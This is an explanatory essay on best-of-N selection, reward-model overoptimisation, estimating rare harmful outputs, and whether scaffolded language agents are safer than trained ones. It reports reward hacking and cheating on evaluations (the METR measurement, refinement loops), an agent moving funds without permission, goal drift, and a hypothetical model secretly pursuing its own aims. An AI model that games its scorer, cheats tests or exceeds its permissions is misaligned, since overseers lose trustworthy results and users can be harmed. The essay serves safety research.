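The reference distribution has to be safe because selection multiplies its existing rate of harm. For a language model, that distribution depends on the prompt. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) describes models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers with very weak guarantees, because their q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. Few people write an opening like "I am the world's best virologist, and here is my plan", so a model that continues it is far from typical human text before any loop starts.

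The harm from a single output also has to be limited, because Nε bounds only how often harm occurs, and the expected damage can reach Nε times the size of the harm. If Nε is 0.1%, a harm worth $1 million costs up to $1,000 per run on average, and one worth $1 trillion costs up to $1 billion. Another reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that the guarantee fails if the hidden cost has no upper limit, and the essay's author doubts that useful limits exist.

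*When to use quantilization* considers other assumptions about harm. If no action can do more than a fixed amount of damage, a program may do better by maximising and accepting that loss. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, quantilizing has no guarantee. The base actions may do little harm on average only because rare great benefits offset rare disasters, and the top fraction might contain the disasters without the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation is safe. The essay treats this as the realistic model for a fully general, autonomous task, and leaves open whether quantilizing would work for narrower ones.

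The bound also applies to harm in one output at a time. If ten answers are each harmless but together make up a dangerous recipe, ε has to be defined for the whole set.

### Estimating how rare the harmful outputs are

The bound is useful only to someone who knows ε. If a tester draws 10,000 samples from a prompt and none is harmful, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on ε is about three in 10,000. At that limit, the chance that best-of-1,000 returns a harmful output could be as high as 26%. Lowering this ceiling to 0.1% by the same method would take about three million harmless samples for that one prompt.

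Angell and colleagues tested how much a single sample can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models with safety training, and had a trained judge score the replies. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
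| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

To avoid drawing 10,000 samples each time, they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes it more willing to comply, and then sampled from that version. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

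estimate of ε = average of [p_original(y) / p_unsafe(y)] over the samples, counting harmless replies as 0

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write some harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights. The researchers could check it only against runs of 10,000 samples, which are too small to test much lower estimates, such as the one in eight million for Llama's reply about xenophobia.

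In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated instead. They measured the probability of a harmful output for each of a few hundred prompts and used the ten highest values to forecast the highest among many thousands of prompts. Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000.

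In tests on Claude models with up to 90,000 prompts, these forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

An estimate that is too low is especially dangerous here because the loop multiplies it by N, and an estimate of zero gives a ceiling of zero however many samples the loop draws. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. They found that methods which search for triggering inputs often returned zero for the rarest events. Their own method breaks a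 rare event into stages, for example treating a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive one-in-ten events. It was often the most accurate when errors in either direction counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better, which suggests using a pessimistic estimator for a safety bound.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a similar staged method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, without access to a model's internals. They studied ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. They looked not for harmful content but for replies that waste computation by being extremely long or, in the open models, repetitive. The estimated probabilities apply to artificial prompts that a program assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers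 say not to read them as rates in real use.

The last two methods also measure a different quantity from ε in the best-of-N bound. They make the model deterministic and estimate how often a random prompt triggers the behaviour, whereas ε is the chance that a random sample from one prompt is harmful. Angell and colleagues estimate ε directly, but only for single replies from models that don't write out long reasoning first. They suggest extending the method to conversations by simulating the user. Extending it to an agent loop would also require simulating the tool results, error messages and web pages that enter the prompt between calls.

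## What happens when the loop optimises a flawed verifier?

A flawed verifier that only accepts or rejects answers caps a loop's accuracy, but one that ranks answers can make accuracy fall as the number of samples, N, rises. This happened beyond 400 samples in Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. The decline is called overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

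### A few bad answers with very high scores

Suppose a programmer replaces the leap-year tests with a reward model that scores each function out of ten. As before, 20% of the core model's functions are right, and they score 8. Nearly all the wrong ones score lower. But one function in a thousand is wrong and has long, confident comments about the calendar, and the reward model gives it 10.

Best-of-N returns a right function when the sample contains at least one right function and no overrated one. The chance of this is

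0.999^N − 0.799^N

The first term is the chance that no sample is overrated, and the second removes the cases in which every sample is an ordinary wrong function. On a harder problem that the core model gets right only 1% of the time, the second term becomes 0.989^N.

| Samples (N) | Leap-year function (20% right) | Harder problem (1% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 88% | 9% |
| 24 | 97% | 21% |
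| 100 | 90% | 57% |
| 239 | 79% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The best N is 24 for the leap-year function and 239 for the harder problem, so no single N suits both. By N = 1,000 the two columns agree, because the sample almost certainly contains a correct function and the outcome depends only on whether it also contains an overrated one.

The reward model in this example is very accurate by ordinary standards. A tester who checked 100 random functions would have a 90% chance of finding none that the model overrates.

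### The 2022 experiment and its formula

Measuring this effect properly requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

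For best-of-N, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the core model, which they computed as log N − (N − 1)/N. The coefficient α sets how much the first bit of selection helps, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 147 samples, with a gain of 1.00. The gain is still 0.95 at 1,000 samples and 0.66 at 60,000, and it would reach zero only at about 24 million. Best-of-N overoptimises slowly because its divergence grows with the logarithm of N.

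Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A core model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

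Their explanation separates several versions of Goodhart's law. In the mildest, the score equals true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true quality of an answer with a given score is a fixed share of that score's distance above average:

share = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the verifier's noise has the same variance as true quality, half of any apparent improvement is real on average. True quality therefore keeps rising with the score, but more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot make it peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on answers unlike those it trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

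The gold reward was a model's output, so the experiment leaves out any gap between that model's scores and what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their new law, derived from information theory, accounted for 97–99% of the variation in their results, both for best-of-N and for another optimisation method. Their gold standard is also a reward model, so the study improves the measurement but leaves out the same gap.

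### When the errors have heavy tails

The reassuring result about noise depends on the noise rarely taking extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where extreme values are more common, writing the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

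When the average score is 0, an answer could score 10 by combining a quality of 5 with an error of 5, or average quality with an error of 10. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first combination is about e²⁵, or 72 billion, times as likely, so high scores usually indicate good answers. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a very large error is the more likely explanation, and a high score is almost no evidence of quality.

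Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. They assume the verifier's error is independent of answer quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of accepted answers approaches that of a random answer as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls away quickly enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

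Limiting KL divergence doesn't help when the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t², and a system must raise its average score by 10. It could produce an error of 1,000 one time in 100, which gives a KL divergence from the core model of about 0.08 nats, or an error of a million one time in 100,000, which gives about 0.00015 nats. The larger the error it exploits, the smaller the divergence, and the average quality of its answers never improves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

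They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. An automated search found high-scoring strings of tokens, but a system that used the best of them 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The larger model's scores for random strings were more ambiguous. On this evidence, the reward models of the time had light-tailed scores.

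The good result requires the error to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues say this independence seems not to hold in practice. In the leap-year example, scores never exceed ten, so nothing is heavy-tailed, but accuracy still falls towards zero because the large errors all belong to wrong functions.

### Finding the peak

If the true reward rises and then falls, a programmer could aim to stop at the top. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. They replace each score by its percentile u, the share of the core model's answers that score lower. Best-of-N then picks an answer at percentile u with density N·u^(N − 1), and its expected true quality is

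f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N · u^(N − 1) du

where r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u. In the leap-year example, r is 1 between u = 0.799 and u = 0.999 and 0 everywhere else, and the integral gives back 0.999^N − 0.799^N.

Their main theorem is that f either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. Which of these happens depends on how quality changes with score at the two ends of the scale:

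- If quality rises with score at both ends, more selection keeps helping.
- If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, f has a peak, and this is overoptimisation.
- If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, selection hurts before it helps.
- If it falls at both ends, any selection hurts.

The theorem covers every bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the good answers lie between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the verifier's score and in the top 1%, and all other answers are bad. Best-of-N is then right 21% of the time with one sample, 33% with three, 17% with 14 and over 99.9% with 1,000, so its accuracy rises, falls and rises again. The proof goes wrong by applying a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. Accuracy has a single peak if true quality rises and then falls just once as the percentile increases. That may well be the usual case, but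 a programmer can't assume it.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, and finds the N at which f stops rising. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. The best λ then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples upward.

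In a second test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The tuned settings reached the peak without the later collapse. Where the small model's scores conflicted with the large one's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, at which the verifier has no effect.

HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers, at least once. That is reasonable if the true judge is a person or an expensive model that can't check every candidate. HedgeTune gives no protection on prompts that differ much from the calibration set, and the table above shows how much the best N can differ between two problems.

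### Coverage and the limits of best-of-N

Without any true scores, the programmer has to rely on general guarantees. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any method of selection can come to an ideal one, given how accurate the verifier is on the core model's typical answers. They measure the verifier's error ε as the root of its mean squared error on those answers. They measure how well the core model covers good answers by

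C = average over the ideal system's answers of [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π\* is the ideal system's distribution and π_ref is the core model's. If the ideal system gives only right answers, in the proportions in which the core model writes them, C is one divided by the share of right answers. It is 5 for the leap-year function and 100 for the harder problem.

No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about a quarter of ε√C. For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms and putting rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

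shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N

The first part shrinks as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second part grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain answers on which the verifier is unreliable. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is smallest at N = 100, where it is 0.15. At N = 10,000 the second part alone is 1, so the guarantee is vacuous.

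Even the best N does worse than the theoretical limit. Its shortfall scales with ε^(2/3) and the limit scales with ε, so an error of 0.001 could cost around 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues trace this to N doing two jobs: it sets how many answers the loop sees and how greedily it chooses among them. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
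2. Find a threshold λ at which the average of max((score − λ)/β, 0) over the answers equals 1.
3. Go through the answers, accepting each at random with a probability proportional to that quantity, and return the first one accepted.

A larger β makes the method more conservative. The weight rises linearly with the score, so no answer can become more than roughly 1/β times as likely as under the core model, however many samples the loop draws. The guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant and doesn't weaken as N grows.

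The experiments are less clear-cut than the theory. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the weakest of four reward models, plain best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With one of the stronger reward models, best-of-N raised it by 12.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.0%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison used the best β for the pessimistic method but an untuned N for best-of-N. The theory explains the near-ties, because best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to the limit on questions with only right and wrong answers.

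### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is a poor method in general. They argue that reward models for open-ended text learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so the size of a score may mean little. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks. They therefore measure the verifier by how often it misorders two typical answers, and measure success by the win rate. The win rate is how often the true judge prefers the loop's answer to a fresh one from the core model.

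On these terms, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most about N times the rate of wrongly ordered pairs, plus a term that falls as the core model's coverage improves. With the right N, no other selection method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block also prove that the method of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than theirs when the goal is win rate.

The two results are compatible because their measures treat rare disasters differently. If a loop returns a terrible answer 1% of the time, its win rate falls by at most about one percentage point, however bad the answer is, but its average reward falls by 10 if the answer is worth −1,000. The examples that make best-of-N look bad in the earlier theory depend on a small set of answers that the verifier badly misjudges. Win rate is a sensible measure for comparing chatbots, but average reward is better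 for a coding agent that could delete someone's files.

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N still overoptimises when N is too large, even when measured by win rate. They instead draw N answers, keep the best N/M, and return one of those at random. This is the quantilizer from the previous section with q = 1/M, reached from a different starting point. With M fixed, raising N only makes the estimate of the top fraction more precise.

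With M = 24 and 10,000 samples of the leap-year function, the top 417 contain about ten overrated functions and the rest are right, so the loop is right 97.6% of the time. Best-of-10,000 would almost never be right. On the harder problem, M = 90 gives about 90%, compared with 72% for best-of-N at its best N. M = 90 also gives 91% on the leap-year function, so the choice of M depends less on difficulty than the choice of N did. Someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual method where the decline at large N doesn't matter.

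### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Both of those remedies limit how far the loop moves from the core model overall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this penalises unusual good answers along with unusual bad ones, and propose adjusting the score of each answer instead:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × unfamiliarity

One method measures how unfamiliar an answer is by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the core model's ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, and the size of its error becomes the penalty. The training needs prompts but no human labels.

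The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to N = 512 samples per question, and the small network was trained only on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Choosing by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
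| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse. Familiarity resembles self-consistency, which also favours answers the core model usually produces, and both should fail on problems where the model rarely produces the right answer.

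### What separates the four results

All four papers agree that best-of-N with an imperfect score eventually gets worse as N grows, and that the loop should control how hard it selects separately from how much it samples, or else stop at the right N. They are not fully independent witnesses, since Adam Block is an author of three of them. Their assumptions differ as follows:

| Work | Measure of success | What it assumes about the verifier | What the user must supply |
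|---|---|---|---|
| Khalaf and colleagues | Average true reward | Quality rises and falls once with score | True scores for some answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Average true reward | Small squared error on typical answers | A caution setting, β |
| Sriraman and Block | Win rate | Few wrongly ordered pairs of typical answers | A selection limit, M |
| Yu and colleagues | Correct answers | Errors occur on unfamiliar answers | Typical prompts and a penalty strength, λ |

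The last three all assume that the verifier is trustworthy on the core model's ordinary output. That is plausible when the core model writes answers without regard to the verifier, but much less plausible when the loop shows the model the verifier's scores.

### Loops that return the score to the model

Best-of-N doesn't feed the verifier's scores back to the core model. A refinement loop puts the score or critique into the next prompt, so the model can tailor its next answer to the verifier, and answers that the verifier overrates may become more common with each round. If the probability of the one-in-a-thousand function in the leap-year example tripled each round, it would reach 24% after five rounds, so the Nε bound would no longer hold with a fixed ε.

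Jane Pan and colleagues (2024) tested such a loop on essay editing in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One call to a language model revised an essay, and another call to the same model scored it and gave feedback. The model's scores drifted away from human judgements of the same essays. The size of the model and whether the two calls shared the same context affected how far the scores drifted. Using one model for both jobs is a particular risk, since a model that accepts a bad argument when editing will probably accept it when scoring too.

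*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies loops in which a model's outputs affect the outside world and the results feed back to the model. In one case, a model writes posts for a social network and sees how much engagement its earlier posts received. Over the rounds, its posts become more engaging and also more toxic. In another, an agent has to pay a bill, gets an error because the account is short of money, and moves funds from another account without permission. The error message serves as the verifier, but it indicates only that the payment failed, and nothing in the loop checks whether the transfer was allowed.

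### When the model attends to the scorer

Gao and colleagues left out of their experiment the version of Goodhart's law in which the system deliberately manipulates the measure. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that illustrates the problem. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't regard the figures as robust.

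A run that ended in a cheat might have succeeded or failed by honest means. Counting it as a success can only raise the estimate of the model's time horizon, and counting it as a failure can only lower it, so neither choice recovers the time horizon the model would have shown without cheating. A developer who puts such a model in a loop has the same problem with every score the loop records.

This also weakens the remedies above. Suppose the core model has learned what the leap-year reward model scores highly, and 5% of its functions are now wrong and overrated, up from 0.1%. The success rate of best-of-24 falls from 97% to 29%. Returning a random function from the top 1/24, which had been right 97.6% of the time, now always fails, because overrated functions fill that whole fraction. A penalty for unfamiliar answers does little, since the overrated functions are now part of the core model's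 ordinary output. The programmer could raise the success rate to 80% by choosing M = 4, but would first need to find out how common the overrated functions are, using checks other than the reward model.

The finding that larger core models overoptimise no faster deserves caution for the same reason. It came from models that wrote an answer and had it scored. A reasoning model with tools can read the test files, work out how the scorer behaves and try several ways to get around it within a single attempt, so even best-of-1 is a search against the verifier.

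## Is a heuristic model in a loop safer than an equally capable trained agent?

Suppose two systems can run a three-month software project equally well. The first is a model that learned mainly by predicting human text, inside a scaffold that stores the goal, the task list and a record of past work. The second is a model trained by reinforcement learning on whole projects and rewarded when they succeeded, and it needs only a simple loop to carry out its commands. Some writers on AI risk think the first is much safer, because people can read and edit its goal and plans, and nobody trained its core model to get results over months.

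The safety argument is strong for a heuristic model in a loop, but few leading agents now fit that description, because their core models are reasoning models. The experimental evidence is also indirect, since researchers have mostly compared one model with and without a scaffold, or in several scaffolds, rather than a scaffolded model with a trained agent of equal ability.

### The case for language agents

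The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for scaffolds in an essay for a contest on AI risk. Their essay is about language agents, which combine a language model with files that store beliefs, desires, plans and observations as ordinary sentences. Code controls which sentences go into each prompt and what happens to the reply.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built with GPT-3.5 in 2023. Each resident starts with a short text about their job, relationships and goals. The program records the resident's observations in a file, has the model rate how important each memory is, and puts the relevant ones into a prompt that asks for the next day's plan. One resident, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking people to vote for him. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Anyone could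 have opened the files and read his goal, memories and plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents largely avoid two familiar problems with training for outcomes: rewards that fail to capture what the designers want, and goals that generalise wrongly. They also say that people can understand why the agents act as they do, and that the core model is poorly placed to pursue aims of its own.

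### Does a written goal control the agent?

In reinforcement learning, the designer has to express the goal as a numerical reward. Popov and colleagues wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. In a new setting with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys.

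Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to avoid both mistakes. If the user writes "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", the core model's common sense would rule out flipping the brick. The user can also explain that keys are only useful for opening chests, or add limits such as not harming people.

Arghal and colleagues tested the claim about keys directly in mazes. The prompt stated the goal correctly, yet GPT-OSS-20B often went for keys it didn't need. That model was trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so the result doesn't show that a core trained only on text would do the same.

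Long tasks add a further difficulty. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 each manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input, set a goal such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails from simulated colleagues arguing for a competing goal, such as profit, but were never ordered to switch goals.

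The drift score compares each run with a run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding an emphatic instruction to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly for every model. This supports the claim that people can steer such an agent by editing text, but it also shows how much drift depends on the wording.

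The emphatic instruction was not enough to prevent drift in a harder version of the test. The agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters, as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then switch back to that goal. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drift grew with the length of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs. But after the longest first phase, with the emails and articles added, it often failed to sell the unsuitable shares it already held, and it scored 0.72.

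Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the instruction was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies, which suggests that the models were continuing the pattern in their context. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

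Another test emptied the conversation history before the final phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio, and the upward trend disappeared. A scaffold can do this routinely by storing the goal and the state of the task in files and starting each phase with a fresh prompt, but the agent then loses anything useful that wasn't saved. The models are two years old and the experiment used one simulated job, so newer agents may drift at different rates.

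If the scaffold uses a reward model to choose among candidate plans, the loop can overoptimise the reward model's score regardless of the written goal.

### How much do readable plans reveal?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the computation inside each call remains opaque. They compare it to the activity of neurons, which nobody needs to decode to understand why a person went to the shops. Because a language agent's plans are sentences, a less capable but better understood model could check each plan for danger, and a program could stop the agent if a plan fails the check.

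The safety argument depends on the agent's text being a true account of what drives it. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes justified an answer the prompt had hinted at without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent would not receive biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Their first reply is weak for any agent that reads email or web pages. The messages in the investment experiment were biased prompts, and they changed what the agents bought.

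Even without deception, people may misread the text. *Scaffolded LLMs* gives the example of "glitch tokens", odd strings that made some GPT-3 models respond unpredictably. It also warns that a harmful pattern in the training data could stay dormant until a prompt resembles its original context. For example, references to Renaissance Italy might set off Machiavellian behaviour. The essay leaves open how much training on human feedback reduces this risk.

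The amount of text is a more ordinary obstacle to oversight. The 64-quarter phase in the investment experiment averaged about 91,000 tokens, or roughly 70,000 words, which would take a person four to five hours to read. A company with a thousand such agents would need other models to do most of the reading, so its oversight would be limited by how well those models did it.

A system with readable plans still has an advantage over one that stores nothing in words. But a trained reasoning model also writes out its working, so the two designs differ less in this respect than the language agents and game-playing systems that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared. The scaffold's remaining advantage is that ordinary code reads the plan and acts on it. If a plan says to run the tests and then email the client, the code can block the email.

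### What if the core model has aims of its own?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, GPT-10, that has unexpectedly developed goals. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this would be very difficult. The model isn't told in its prompts that its answers are driving an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. To carry out a long plan, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

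One reader objected that developers already train models on whole conversations and tasks, and will probably train special versions for use in agents. Such training would in effect inform the model that it is part of an agent, and would bring back the problem of goals that generalise wrongly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that the core model would still have to

- work out that a particular prompt comes from an agent that can act in the world;
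- form a plan for manipulating that agent;
- store the plan where a later call can find it but an observer can't.

They added that a model trained as an agent and then left to run on its own is a different system from the one they defend. The reader accepted this but doubted that developers would limit themselves to the safer kind.

Current practice makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being used as an agent. Developers reportedly tune some models for particular harnesses, and many agents' prompts describe their role and tools. In the investment experiment, the system prompt told the model it was a portfolio manager who could buy and sell shares, so it didn't have to work out that it was taking actions.

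The need for secret notes is a better safeguard, but it doesn't cover every case. A plan with many steps has to be stored between calls, whereas a fixed preference is in the weights and so is present in every call. If training had given the model a slight preference for code that only it could maintain, each call could act on that preference without a message from an earlier one.

A developer who wants to keep the safety advantage would therefore have to limit how the core model learns. Rewarding the model for the success of entire projects creates much more pressure towards long-range aims than rewarding it for accurate answers to short questions. Training the core on the best results of its own loop, as rStar-Math did for mathematics, would add some of the same pressure if the loop's task were running a company. Even with the core model frozen, an automated search through thousands of scaffold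 designs for the one that earns the most money might have a similar effect, because it could favour designs that pursue profit in ways nobody specified.

### What the argument does to the odds

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on their conclusion. They start from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence into steps. The probabilities, each conditional on the previous steps, are:

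| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
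| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions are illustrative values for phrases such as "very substantially", so the table shows what follows from the essay's judgements but doesn't test them. The overall figures are also meant to include the chance that developers build some other kind of system.

That last condition is very demanding. Suppose language agents carried no risk and trained agents kept Carlsmith's 10%. For the total risk to be 0.05%, the chance that the decisive systems are trained agents could be at most one in 200. For a total of 1.9%, it could be at most 19%. If the two designs were equally likely, the total risk would be 5%, which is still half of Carlsmith's estimate. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on which design developers build as on how safe language agents are.

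### Ability that other people can add

A scaffold is code, and people who didn't train the model can write it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing among answers. It expresses each gain as a multiple of training computation. A technique that raises a model's score as much as five times the training computation would has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

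Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training computation. The extra computation per answer ranged from none to a hundredfold or more. A small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, drew a million samples per problem and outperformed a version with about 100 times as much training that drew 1,000 samples.

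These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does well. Combining techniques probably doesn't multiply their gains. The measure doesn't apply to many agent scaffolds, because a bare model that can't browse the web or run code will fail the task however long it was trained.

They draw three conclusions for tests of dangerous abilities:

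- Evaluators should use the best enhancements available, not the bare model.
- They should treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better enhancement after release.
- Developers should leave a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before the model reaches a dangerous level.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is an example of a buffer. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. The 10% pass mark is sensible because, by the search formula, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of finding a solution within 22 attempts, if the attempts are independent and a sound verifier is available.

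Choosing the best enhancement is hard because results vary so much between scaffolds. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 programming tasks. The model solved one task (2%) in the open-source harness OpenCode and six (12%) in the code editor Cursor's harness. With so few tasks solved, some of the gap may be luck, but an evaluator who had tried only OpenCode would have had a poor idea of what the model could do.

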